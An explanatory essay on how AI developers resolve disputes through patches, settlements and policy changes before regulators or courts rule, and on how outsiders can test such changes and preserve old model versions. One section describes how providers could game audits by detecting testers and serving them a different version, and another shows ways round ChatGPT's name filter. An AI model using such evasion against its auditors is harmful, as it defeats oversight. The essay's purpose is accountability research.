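# How AI developers settle disputes about their models before auditors, oversight boards or courts rule

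## What outside review provides, and how a developer can act before it

AI developers can usually change a product within days of a complaint about it. The courts, regulators and other outside bodies that might judge the complaint take months or years. In between, a developer can repair the system, rewrite its own rules, publish an explanation, bargain with a regulator or pay the person who complained. An act of this kind is a *pre-emption*: something a developer does that ends or reshapes a dispute about its AI system before an outside body has ruled. (US lawyers use the same word for federal law displacing state law, which is a separate subject.)

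In a hypothetical case, a person on a blood thinner misses a dose and asks a chatbot what to do. The chatbot advises doubling the next day's dose. The person does so, bleeds, spends four nights in hospital, and complains to the developer and a regulator. Within a week, the developer has changed the system so that it answers the same question by advising the user to call a pharmacist. The regulator would need eighteen months to gather documents, hear from the company and write a decision.

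The advice to double the dose is the *contested behavior*, meaning something an AI system did, or can do, that someone says is harmful, unlawful or against the developer's own rules. Several parts of the product could cause it. One is the *model version*, a particular trained model whose numbers stay fixed after training. Another is the *system prompt*, standing instructions that the developer writes and the model receives before every conversation. The product may also have a *filter*, a separate program that screens questions or answers and blocks some of them. To stop the bad advice, the developer might have retrained the model, added a line about missed doses to the system prompt, or set the filter to catch questions about blood thinners. Any change to a deployed system that is meant to stop a behavior is a *patch*. If the developer gives no public notice, it is a *quiet patch*, and the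 user sees only that the answer is different.

### Who can rule, and how long it takes

An *outside adjudicator* is a court, regulator, oversight board or independent auditor that can reach its own *finding*, a stated conclusion about what happened or whether someone broke a rule. Adjudicators differ greatly in what they can force a developer to do.

Courts have the strongest powers. A judge can make a company hand over documents, order it to pay the injured person, and issue an *injunction*, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary injunction within weeks. A full trial takes much longer. In the year to September 2025, the median federal civil case that ended during trial had taken 30.7 months, according to the U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. In the year to June 2026, the median wait from filing to civil trial was 29.9 months in the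 Northern District of California, which includes San Francisco and several of the large AI developers, and 38.4 months in the Southern District of New York, according to U.S. Courts figures.

Only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025, or about 0.4%, ended during trial. One Florida district accounts for 148,428 of the cases and raises the overall median duration to 15.6 months, but even without that district the share is only about 0.7%. Judges also decide cases without a trial, so the share that produces a legal ruling is higher. Still, 52,285 cases ended with no court action, after a median of about five months.

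Regulators can investigate without waiting for anyone to sue. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. It can request information, request access to a model for its own tests, require measures against a risk, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The power to request documents comes from the EU AI Act's *Article 91*, and a company that refuses risks a fine for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Individuals can report suspected breaches through an online complaint tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

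However, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, its "first tool of choice", and may use its formal powers if those are not enough. The dialogues are intended to give a developer the opportunity to change its conduct before anyone opens a formal case. The office's capacity may matter too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

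Eighteen months is a realistic estimate of how long a regulator takes to reach a decision. New EU rules meant to speed up cross-border data-protection cases give the lead authority 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, plus up to 12 more if the case is complex, according to the European Parliament's *Data protection*. Parliament and the member states' governments adopted the rules in November 2025 (Pingen, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*, 2026), but they apply only from 2 April 2027 (law firm Arthur Cox, 2025). In Britain, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, opened a case about X and its Grok chatbot on 12 January 2026, and it was still open at the update of 14 October (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

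Part of the delay comes from making the process fair. Ofcom has to give a company it investigates a full opportunity to put its side. If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom issues a provisional decision with its reasons, and the company responds before Ofcom makes a final decision. A regulator could finish sooner by skipping these steps, but its findings would be less credible.

A company can also fund a board to judge it. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Under its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), the board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within 90 days of announcing the selection, so about six months in all. An expedited case takes at most 30 days. Meta cannot take back the money it has put into the trust that pays for the board, but it decides on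 future funding. The board has much less power than a court to obtain evidence. Meta promises to supply what the board reasonably needs, but for anything beyond a short list of basic facts, the wording is that Meta "may provide" it.

The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts are binding and its policy recommendations are advisory, a division that goes back to Facebook's *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions* (2021). In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), board members Yoshino and Lemos count more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, roughly 75% of which Meta has adopted in whole or in part. They urge the developers of the most capable AI models to consider independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions. The existing board probably could not hear the blood-thinner complaint even if the chatbot were Meta's,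 because private messages are outside its remit.

Independent auditors usually have the least power to compel anything. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who let outsiders see non-public information typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. We therefore can't give a typical duration. Auditors, unlike a judge looking at a past accident, also examine a product that keeps changing, so a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit can mislead within days or weeks. If an auditor tested the chatbot in the week of the complaint, that version might no longer exist by the time the report appeared.

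### What a ruling supplies

A ruling on the blood-thinner case could do four things. It could give the person who went to hospital a remedy, such as money or a corrected product. It could establish what the chatbot answered, which part of the system failed, how many other people got the same advice, and whether the developer had earlier warnings. It could become a *precedent*, a ruling that guides or binds later cases, for instance by holding that a chatbot offering dosage advice must meet the same standard as the leaflet in the box. And it could give other developers a reason to take care before anyone complains to them.

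A developer that patches the model in the first week, apologizes and pays the hospital bill may give the injured person the full remedy a court would have ordered, two years sooner. It may also do more for that person than the regulator could, because none of the Commission's powers listed above would compensate them.

The patch leaves the other three undone. Nobody outside the company knows whether the fault lay in the model version or in a filter that should have caught the answer, and nobody knows how many other patients doubled a dose. The developer may know, and may publish what it knows, but its account is not an independent finding. No rule exists for the next chatbot that gives dosage advice, so a rival whose chatbot has the same flaw can still argue that the law is unsettled. The patch also deters little, because it cost the developer only a few days of engineering work. Bad publicity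 might add to the deterrent if the complaint became public, but if the developer patches the model quietly and makes a private payment, other developers might never hear of it.

Adjudicators vary in how much of this they provide. A court can in principle supply all four, though its precedent may not be binding. Lower courts must follow an appeal court's ruling, but other courts can choose whether to follow a trial judge's. A regulator's decision is strong on facts and deterrence. Meta's board can order a post restored or removed but can't award damages. It arguably contributes most by setting rules, since Yoshino and Lemos hold that publishing reasoned decisions creates precedent. An auditor produces findings, but outsiders may see only a summary.

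Lawyers have long argued over how much it matters that the last three go missing. Fiss (2009), in *The History of an Idea*, traced the view that the purpose of adjudication is "justice, not peace" back to the civil rights era. On that view, a quiet resolution that satisfies both sides may still fail the public. Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, replied that Fiss relies on the courts "perhaps disproportionately" to state society's values. In the chatbot case, their argument would be that a legislature or a medical regulator could write the rule on dosage advice without a lawsuit. That seems right about the rule but is less convincing about the facts, because whoever writes the rule would still need to find out what went wrong, and the company holds the records.

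The court statistics show that few civil cases reach trial, so a developer that acts early usually gives up only a chance of a ruling, and often a small one. The chance is larger if a regulator has already opened a formal case or an oversight board has selected one.

### What counts as pre-emption

Developers often change their models for reasons unrelated to complaints. If the company in the example had found the bad dosage advice in its own testing and corrected it before anyone raised it, that would be ordinary maintenance. The same patch is pre-emption if a dispute already exists and an outside body has it or could soon have it. A complaint to the company's help desk can be enough if the user could realistically take it to a regulator or a court next. A change that affects neither the contested behavior nor the dispute, such as a faster response time, is not pre-emption, even if it ships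 on the same day as the patch.

Whether a change counts as pre-emption doesn't depend on the developer's intent, so the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. An engineer who wants to protect the next patient and a lawyer who wants the problem gone before the regulator looks may ask for the same change to the chatbot, and the regulator then faces the same altered system. Outsiders can rarely tell which motive was at work, and most companies will have some of each. A scheduled upgrade that happens to remove the dosage advice in the second week is therefore pre-emption too.

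Developers have five main ways to do it:

- They can patch the system, so that the contested behavior stops.
- They can reword their own rules, such as a usage policy or a *safety framework* (a developer's published rules on which safeguards a model needs at which level of risk), so that the behavior no longer breaks them or the standard for judging it changes.
- They can publish their own account of what happened, which may become the accepted version before any investigator has seen the records.
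- They can offer a regulator binding promises in return for closing the case without finding a breach, an outcome known as a *commitments decision*.
- They can settle privately with the person who complained, usually for money and often on condition of silence.

A developer can combine these, but none of them automatically ends the outside review. X announced measures against the Grok images three days after the British case opened, and Ofcom (2026) welcomed the step but kept investigating. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes a category of binding decision for cases in which Meta changes its mind after the board has selected them.

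### The two starting positions

The first reason to act early is to protect the next patient. It would be indefensible for a developer to know that its chatbot is giving dangerous advice and leave it running for eighteen months so that a regulator can examine it in its original state. Early action also means that users learn where they stand, the injured person gets paid while the money is still useful, and the company can stop preparing for a case and work on improving the product. Speed is the standard argument for self-governance. Yoshino and Lemos accept the view of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that legislation is essential but slow, and that self-governance by industry is less forceful but more nimble.

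Critics object that a developer that patches, explains and closes its own case decides what went wrong, how serious it was and how to remedy it, and has a financial interest in all three answers. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "grading their own homework" and note that the practice has a checkered record in other industries. According to a commentary in Just Security, accountability inside AI companies often falls short. Its example, which is close to the invented one, is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public and which did not prevent the company from adding mental health capabilities to its main chatbot despite calls for caution, some from former employees. Critics can accept the patch itself and still object that nobody outside the company may ever judge the incident.

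## How a model is changed during a dispute, and how outsiders can test the change

Critics who accept an early patch still want outsiders to be able to check it. How feasible that is depends largely on where in the product the developer made the change. In the blood-thinner case, the developer could act at any of six layers, from blocking certain questions to switching off the whole model. Narrow fixes are generally quick and cheap, and they leave most of the system unchanged.

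### Six places to stop a behavior

The narrowest fix is to block prompts. A filter compares each question with a list of words or patterns and refuses any match before it reaches the main model. An engineer can add an entry within hours. The model stays the same, so it may still give the old advice to a person who writes "warfarin" (a common blood thinner) where the list has "blood thinner", or to anyone using another app that runs the model without the filter. A user who hits the block can at least see that something stopped the question.

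*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions inside stories, incidentally showed how little a filter changes the model behind it. A content filter stopped 585 of 600 attempts to put the questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, which included several of the hardest in the set. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, refused all 120 questions in the benchmark's formal style but accepted some in ordinary prose.

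An output filter checks the answer instead of the question and cuts the answer off if it contains forbidden text. It is about as quick to install. It catches the forbidden text however the user asked for it, but it can miss the same advice in other words. For example, a filter that looks for "double your dose" would let "take two tomorrow" through. The user may see an answer stop mid-sentence.

Editing the system prompt affects every conversation in one product and is easy to undo. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its programming tool Claude Code to keep answers short, then removed it on 20 April, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. But the model may not always follow a new instruction. Companies that connect their own software to the model through its *API* usually write their own system prompts, so the edit doesn't reach them. Outsiders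 can see only that the answers are different, because most developers keep system prompts private.

Routing sends risky-looking requests to a different model. For example, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it routed requests that looked harmful to the older Opus 4.8, according to *ai ban*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt (Masnick, 2026). A developer that already has a router can probably add a topic to it in a day or so. The original model keeps the bad behavior and still receives any request the router fails to recognize. Unless the product displays a notice, the user may not realize that another model answered.

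In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on new examples. This changes the model's internal numbers, so the fix can work even on questions that nobody listed in advance. Fine-tuning typically takes days or weeks, because engineers have to assemble the examples and then check that the training hasn't damaged something else. Side effects are hard to avoid. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models on computer code also detectably changed how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

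An update to a model doesn't necessarily reach every product that carries the model's name. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the model's answers were now more reliable and more focused. The Decoder reported that the update applied only to ChatGPT and left GPT-5.6 Sol unchanged in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. If a developer fixed the dosage advice this way, a tester using one app and a regulator using another could correctly reach different conclusions about the same named model.

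The broadest step is to withdraw the model. According to Masnick, Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5 on a Friday in June 2026, within about a week of releasing them. It was responding to US export controls, which followed the discovery of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had already acted, so this wasn't pre-emption, but it shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. A withdrawal is obvious to everyone, but it also takes the model away from people with harmless uses for it.

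If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), none of these steps affects the copies people have already downloaded. Gao and colleagues counted nine companies selling access to Llama models, and each would have to install a fix itself.

### The names ChatGPT would not write

ChatGPT's name filter is one of the few quiet patches that outsiders have reconstructed. It seems to have begun with complaints about false statements. Voters told Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, that ChatGPT was describing him as a criminal in a foreign bribery scandal that he had in fact reported. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that the chatbot had invented charges, a guilty plea and a prison sentence of two years and three months. A lawyer for Hood said a lawsuit could be a landmark in applying defamation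 law to AI (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI rejected the defamation claim, but prompts about Hood began to return an error message.

A Techdirt reader noticed the error about a month after Hood threatened to sue. Hardly anyone else paid attention until late 2024, when users found that the name "David Mayer" triggered the same error. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* listed six names: Hood, Mayer, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, Guido Scorza and David Faber. Turley, a law professor, had written that ChatGPT made up a sexual harassment accusation and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Scorza, an Italian data protection official, had publicized a request to keep personal data out of the chatbot's answers, but nobody could explain why Faber's name was on the list.

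Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had never complained, asked OpenAI for an explanation. The company's answer appears in an essay reprinted in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI said it treated a tiny number of names this way, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept inventing things about the person. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that had remained largely unchanged, and the company planned to replace it with something more refined. Zittrain's name was there because the company had spot-checked a few professors. OpenAI told The New York Times that it had added Mayer's name by mistake.

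In tests for 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, the filter ended the chat when a user typed a listed name anywhere in a prompt or asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. ChatGPT could still discuss Zittrain normally if it included a middle initial or if the user told it to write "banana" instead of his name. Zittrain concluded that a separate program was checking the output for an exact string of letters. The underlying model could presumably still produce the same false statements if it spelled the name slightly differently.

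OpenAI had a reasonable case for using a coarse filter. Small changes to a prompt can produce very different answers, so, as Zittrain acknowledged, only a coarse filter can reliably remove a particular word. The filter also gave Hood much of what the lawyers' letter demanded, probably within weeks. Techdirt sympathized with OpenAI on the law, arguing that people who publish a chatbot's output without checking it should be liable, but judged that blocking every loud complainant "can't last".

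In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) objected to being deleted instead of corrected, with "little recourse or response", and he told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Users also lost access to accurate information about the people deleted this way and about everyone who shared their names. For well over a year, users saw only an unexplained error. Zittrain proposed an independent record of such interventions, modeled on Lumen, a database that logs legal demands to remove material from Google Search.

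OpenAI lifted the Mayer block within days of the publicity, but the Turley block lasted longer. When the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) asked ChatGPT in April 2025 who Turley was, it repeatedly got the old error. The filter had by then been in place for about two years and had not settled whether the original statements were defamatory.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

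Most changes to a model don't produce error messages like the ones that made the name filter easy to spot. In early March 2026, users of Claude Code began reporting that its answers had become worse. According to one analysis of stored transcripts, the depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. An Anthropic engineer, posting as bcherny, replied that a recent update hid the reasoning from those transcripts without reducing it, and that this had probably distorted the measurement. The engineer also confirmed that two changes in February would have had an effect.

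Anthropic published a fuller explanation in late April, tracing the complaints to three later changes:

- On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It had told users about this one in the product, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure with a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
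- On 16 April it added the instruction to keep answers short. A wider set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

Nobody had accused Anthropic of breaking a law or its own rules, and only part of the story was undisclosed. The episode is useful because the changes were so hard to find. They affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problem at first. None of the changes affected the API, so an outsider who had used it to check the complaints would have found nothing wrong.

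### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the developer in the blood-thinner case announces a fix, and a patients' group then asks the chatbot 300 questions about missed doses. If all 300 answers are safe, the group can work out how often the bad advice might still appear, but it can't conclude that the chatbot has stopped giving it entirely.

If the chatbot fails on a fraction *p* of such questions, each test has a 1 − *p* chance of coming out clean, and the chance that *n* independent tests all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. After 300 clean tests, the group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. In general, the upper limit after *n* clean tests is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. Statisticians call this the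 rule of three.

For a product that handles a million such requests a day, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 10,000 bad answers daily. The real number could be zero, since 3/*n* is only an upper limit, but 300 tests aren't enough to distinguish zero from 10,000. To bring the limit down to ten a day, the group would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

The calculation also requires the tests to be independent and to resemble what people really ask. Complainants tend to break this requirement by repeating the prompt that led to the harm. Suppose the chatbot used to give dangerous advice in answer to 5% of missed-dose questions, and the developer has blocked only the complainant's wording, which accounted for 2% of those dangerous answers. The complainant can repeat the prompt 300 times and get a safe answer every time, even though the overall failure rate has only fallen from 5% to 4.9%.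 Three hundred questions drawn at random from real users would produce about 15 dangerous answers. Similarly, a tester who had typed only "Jonathan Zittrain" into ChatGPT would not have discovered the effect of the middle initial.

Refusals complicate the count further. A tester who wants to know whether the product is safe today can reasonably count a blocked question as a pass. But a tester checking whether the developer has repaired the model learns nothing from blocked questions, and may have only a tiny sample left. In *EnigmaForge*, only 14 of 600 attempts with Fable 5.1 produced answers. If a safety test yielded that few answers and all 14 were clean, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 19%.

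### Detecting a change from outside

Sometimes outsiders want to know whether the developer has changed anything at all. They can't tell from a few answers, because a chatbot normally gives different answers to the same question. Model equality testing, a method described by Gao and colleagues, statistically compares a collection of answers from the product today with one from a reference, such as the same API a month earlier.

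The test they favored lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same *token*, a word or piece of a word. It does this for pairs within the old collection, for pairs within the new one, and for pairs that mix the two, and then calculates

distance = (average match within old) + (average match within new) − 2 × (average match between old and new).

In an invented example, if two old answers agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 12, and an old and a new one agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hasn't changed, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. To check whether 6 is larger than chance would produce, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones,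 it counts as evidence of a change.

The researchers tried this on five open models, using 25 Wikipedia fragments as prompts and collecting an average of ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. They altered the models by adding a hidden watermark to the text or by quantizing them, which means storing their numbers less precisely to save money. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. When a different model was swapped in, the detection rate was 100%, except between some closely related Llama models, where it was around 75%.

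Researchers tested 31 commercial offerings of Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published, and users had no obvious way of knowing this.

The practical difficulty for someone in a dispute with a developer is getting the reference answers. This design needs about 250 from before the patch, and the patient who doubled a dose may have only one screenshot. That is one reason it matters whether anybody keeps the old version. The choice of prompts matters just as much. Wikipedia fragments would almost never have triggered ChatGPT's name filter, so a general-purpose test would have detected no change. A positive result also doesn't show which layer the developer altered, or why. Developers adjust their models all the time. In a document on GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI warns that scores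 for its earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published before.

Later work found the method less reliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to smaller models that a provider had quantized and found that its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve by chance. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results, so a change of software alone might look like a patch, and a real patch might go unnoticed.

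### When the provider knows it is being tested

Everything so far assumes that the tester gets the same product as the public. A provider that recognizes the tester's account or style of questions could send those requests to a different version. In the blood-thinner case, a regulator might run 300 tests without a failure and correctly conclude that the tested version's failure rate was below 1%, even though patients were using another version.

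Research on this problem mostly concerns programs that make yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and it shows more about what providers could do than what they have done. The usual fairness check compares approval rates between two groups. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves that a provider can pass this check by altering very few answers. For example, if the smaller group has 100 people in the audit and its approval rate is ten percentage points too low, the provider can close the gap by changing ten rejections to approvals. The auditor can plant *canaries*, test cases that expose tampering if the provider alters them, but if the provider alters ten of 1,000 answers, each canary has only a 1% chance of being among them. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the provider from tailoring its false answers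 to the particular audit.

Sending all the questions in one batch makes cheating easier, because the provider can work out its honest answers first and then decide which to change. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) considers this situation and has the auditor use knowledge of the field to detect cheating. An auditor who knows roughly how a plausible lending model would decide can become suspicious when the answers don't fit any such model. This is probably harder for chatbots, since many different answers to a question about a missed dose are acceptable.

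Another defense is to make the audit look like normal use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for providers that sometimes mix in a cheaper model or reroute suspicious prompts. The auditor asks ordinary-looking questions, takes one answer to each, and ranks it among many answers generated by a trusted copy of the model. The ranks should spread evenly if the provider is running the same model, so bunching means something is different. The method needs fewer paid requests than a large comparison, but the auditor must have the trusted copy, which, for a closed model, normally only the developer has.

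Regulators may ask for a dedicated audit connection, which is convenient and leaves a clear record. However, as *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) explains, the provider controls both the connection and the product, so an auditor with no other source of data can certify only the connection. The paper suggests comparing the connection's answers with a second source, even a flawed one. In the chatbot case, that might be a few hundred conversations donated by users. If the advice in them was noticeably worse than in the audit, the regulator would have grounds to demand an explanation.

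Asking more questions may not be enough, even if the auditor disguises them carefully. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) links the difficulty to the model's capacity, roughly how complicated a pattern it can represent. A provider with a large-capacity model can always game an audit based only on questions and answers, with little loss of accuracy, and today's chatbots run on very large models. The paper recommends giving regulators more than a model's answers to their questions. The European Commission can already request access to a model for its own tests. To check a patch properly, it would also want the system prompt, the filter settings, the routing rules and the dates each of them changed, because the developer could have made the fix in any of them.

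## Keeping the old version as evidence

In the blood-thinner case, the version that told the patient to double the dose went out of service in the first week. A regulator with full access to today's filters and system prompt would therefore be examining a product that no longer gives the bad advice. To find out why the old version gave it, an investigator would have to run that version again, which is possible only if the developer kept a *snapshot*, a stored, runnable copy of a model version and its settings.

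The patient's screenshot is weak evidence without a copy of the old version. Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, the developer could truthfully report that it had asked the same question again and received a safe answer. If the old version gave dangerous advice 5% of the time, an investigator would need to run it 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that advice at least once. The investigator can't run this test once the old version is gone. The patient can't make a copy because a closed model's weights and conversation records are on the developer's servers.

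### What a reconstruction needs

The weights alone are not enough, since the fault may lie in another part of the product.

| What to keep | What it could show in the blood-thinner case |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Whether the model itself tends to give the advice |
| System prompt | Whether the standing instructions covered missed doses |
| Filters and routing rules | Whether a filter should have caught the answer, or a different model wrote it |
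| Sampling settings | How often the dangerous answer would have appeared |
| Tools and outside data | Whether the chatbot took the advice from a web page |
| Logs | What the patient typed, and what came earlier in the conversation |

Sampling settings, which are easy to overlook, control how random a model's answers are. The main one is the *temperature*, T. The program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, to simplify, that the model has only two options: a safe instruction with a 95% probability and a dangerous one with 5%. At a temperature of 1, the odds are 19 to 1 in favor of the safe instruction. At 0.5, they are 19², or 361 to 1, and the dangerous one appears about 0.3% of the time. If the model had been running at 1, an investigator who tested the right weights at 0.5 could ask the question 300 times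 and still have a 44% chance of never seeing the dangerous instruction.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines a log as any record generated by using the system, including prompts, answers, the model's written reasoning, tool results, timestamps and error codes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends storing these records with an identifier for the model or component that produced them. Without that identifier, an investigator might have the whole conversation but not know which version to rerun.

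The need is greater for *agents*, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using tools. An early step can cause a failure much later, so *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) calls for records of the whole sequence, including as much as possible of the text available to the model at each step. It says that collecting and storing all this efficiently is an unsolved problem.

### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

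EU law comes closest to protecting the old version in Article 73 of the AI Act. The article applies to providers of *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of certain regulated products. It covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the procedure runs as follows:

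1. The provider reports the incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The latest date is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a *widespread infringement*, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several countries. An incomplete first report is acceptable.
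2. The provider investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
3. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities before carrying it out.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

Under the third step, in Article 73(6), the provider has to tell the authorities but doesn't need their permission, and nothing in the paragraph obliges it to keep a copy of the old version. It could send a short notice at nine in the morning and overwrite the system at ten. The paragraph also restricts only investigations that alter the system, so a provider might argue that it doesn't cover a repair made without an investigation.

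The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would make that argument harder. It treats any change that could impair the authorities' assessment as an alteration that the provider must report to them first. Its examples include updating the software or changing the configuration of the components involved, overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and editing log files. On that reading, a provider would have to notify the authorities before changing a filter or a system prompt after an incident.

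The draft does not discuss urgent fixes, where providers most need guidance. The sensible reading is that a provider facing continuing harm should send an incomplete report at once and then apply the fix, since the article allows both. Even then, the authority could examine the old version only if the provider had chosen to save it. The European Commission's draft reporting form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has boxes for the software version and the remedial action taken, but none for whether a copy of the old version exists.

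The final guidance was still unpublished at the time of the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which followed the 2026 amendments. Providers still have reason to be careful. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the maximum fine for breaching the reporting duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and advises companies to include evidence preservation in their incident plans.

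### When the duty starts, and whom it misses

The duty in Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers little or nothing until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 to give companies more time, and they took effect on 27 July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not postpone Article 73, but it delays the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by those dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

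Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the blood-thinner case even after 2028, since a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because a user asks it about medicine. The injury would be serious enough, because the draft guidance counts one that puts someone in hospital as serious harm, and four nights in hospital would qualify. If the developer had sold the chatbot as a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and the separate rules for medical devices would cover the injury.

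A different duty might apply, since providers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills in the details for companies that sign it. They keep certain documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, including descriptions of its architecture, safety tests and safeguards. They keep incident reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The ten-year list doesn't include the model's weights, so in 2030 the AI Office could read a description of the filter that failed in 2026 but might be unable to run the system that the filter was meant to protect.

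### Preservation and incident reports in the United States

American courts impose a broader duty. Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep the evidence relevant to it. A letter from the patient's lawyer would normally trigger this duty, and lawyers call the resulting instruction to staff a *litigation hold*. The developer would then have to suspend routine deletion of the relevant logs and keep the old model version if it matters to the claim, but it wouldn't have to tell a regulator.

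Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can respond to a party's loss of electronic evidence only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it and it can't be restored or replaced from elsewhere. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to repair the harm. The severe sanctions require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. They include telling the jury to presume that the lost material was unfavorable and deciding the whole case against the party that lost it. A developer that overwrote the chatbot in a hurry to protect patients would probably avoid those sanctions.

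These duties can cover very large amounts of data. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. Its duty to preserve new logs under the order ended in September 2025.

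State laws on AI incidents add little to this. California's SB 53 gives the developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that both laws define an incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, and the fourth requires that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One patient's bleeding after bad dosage advice would almost certainly not qualify.

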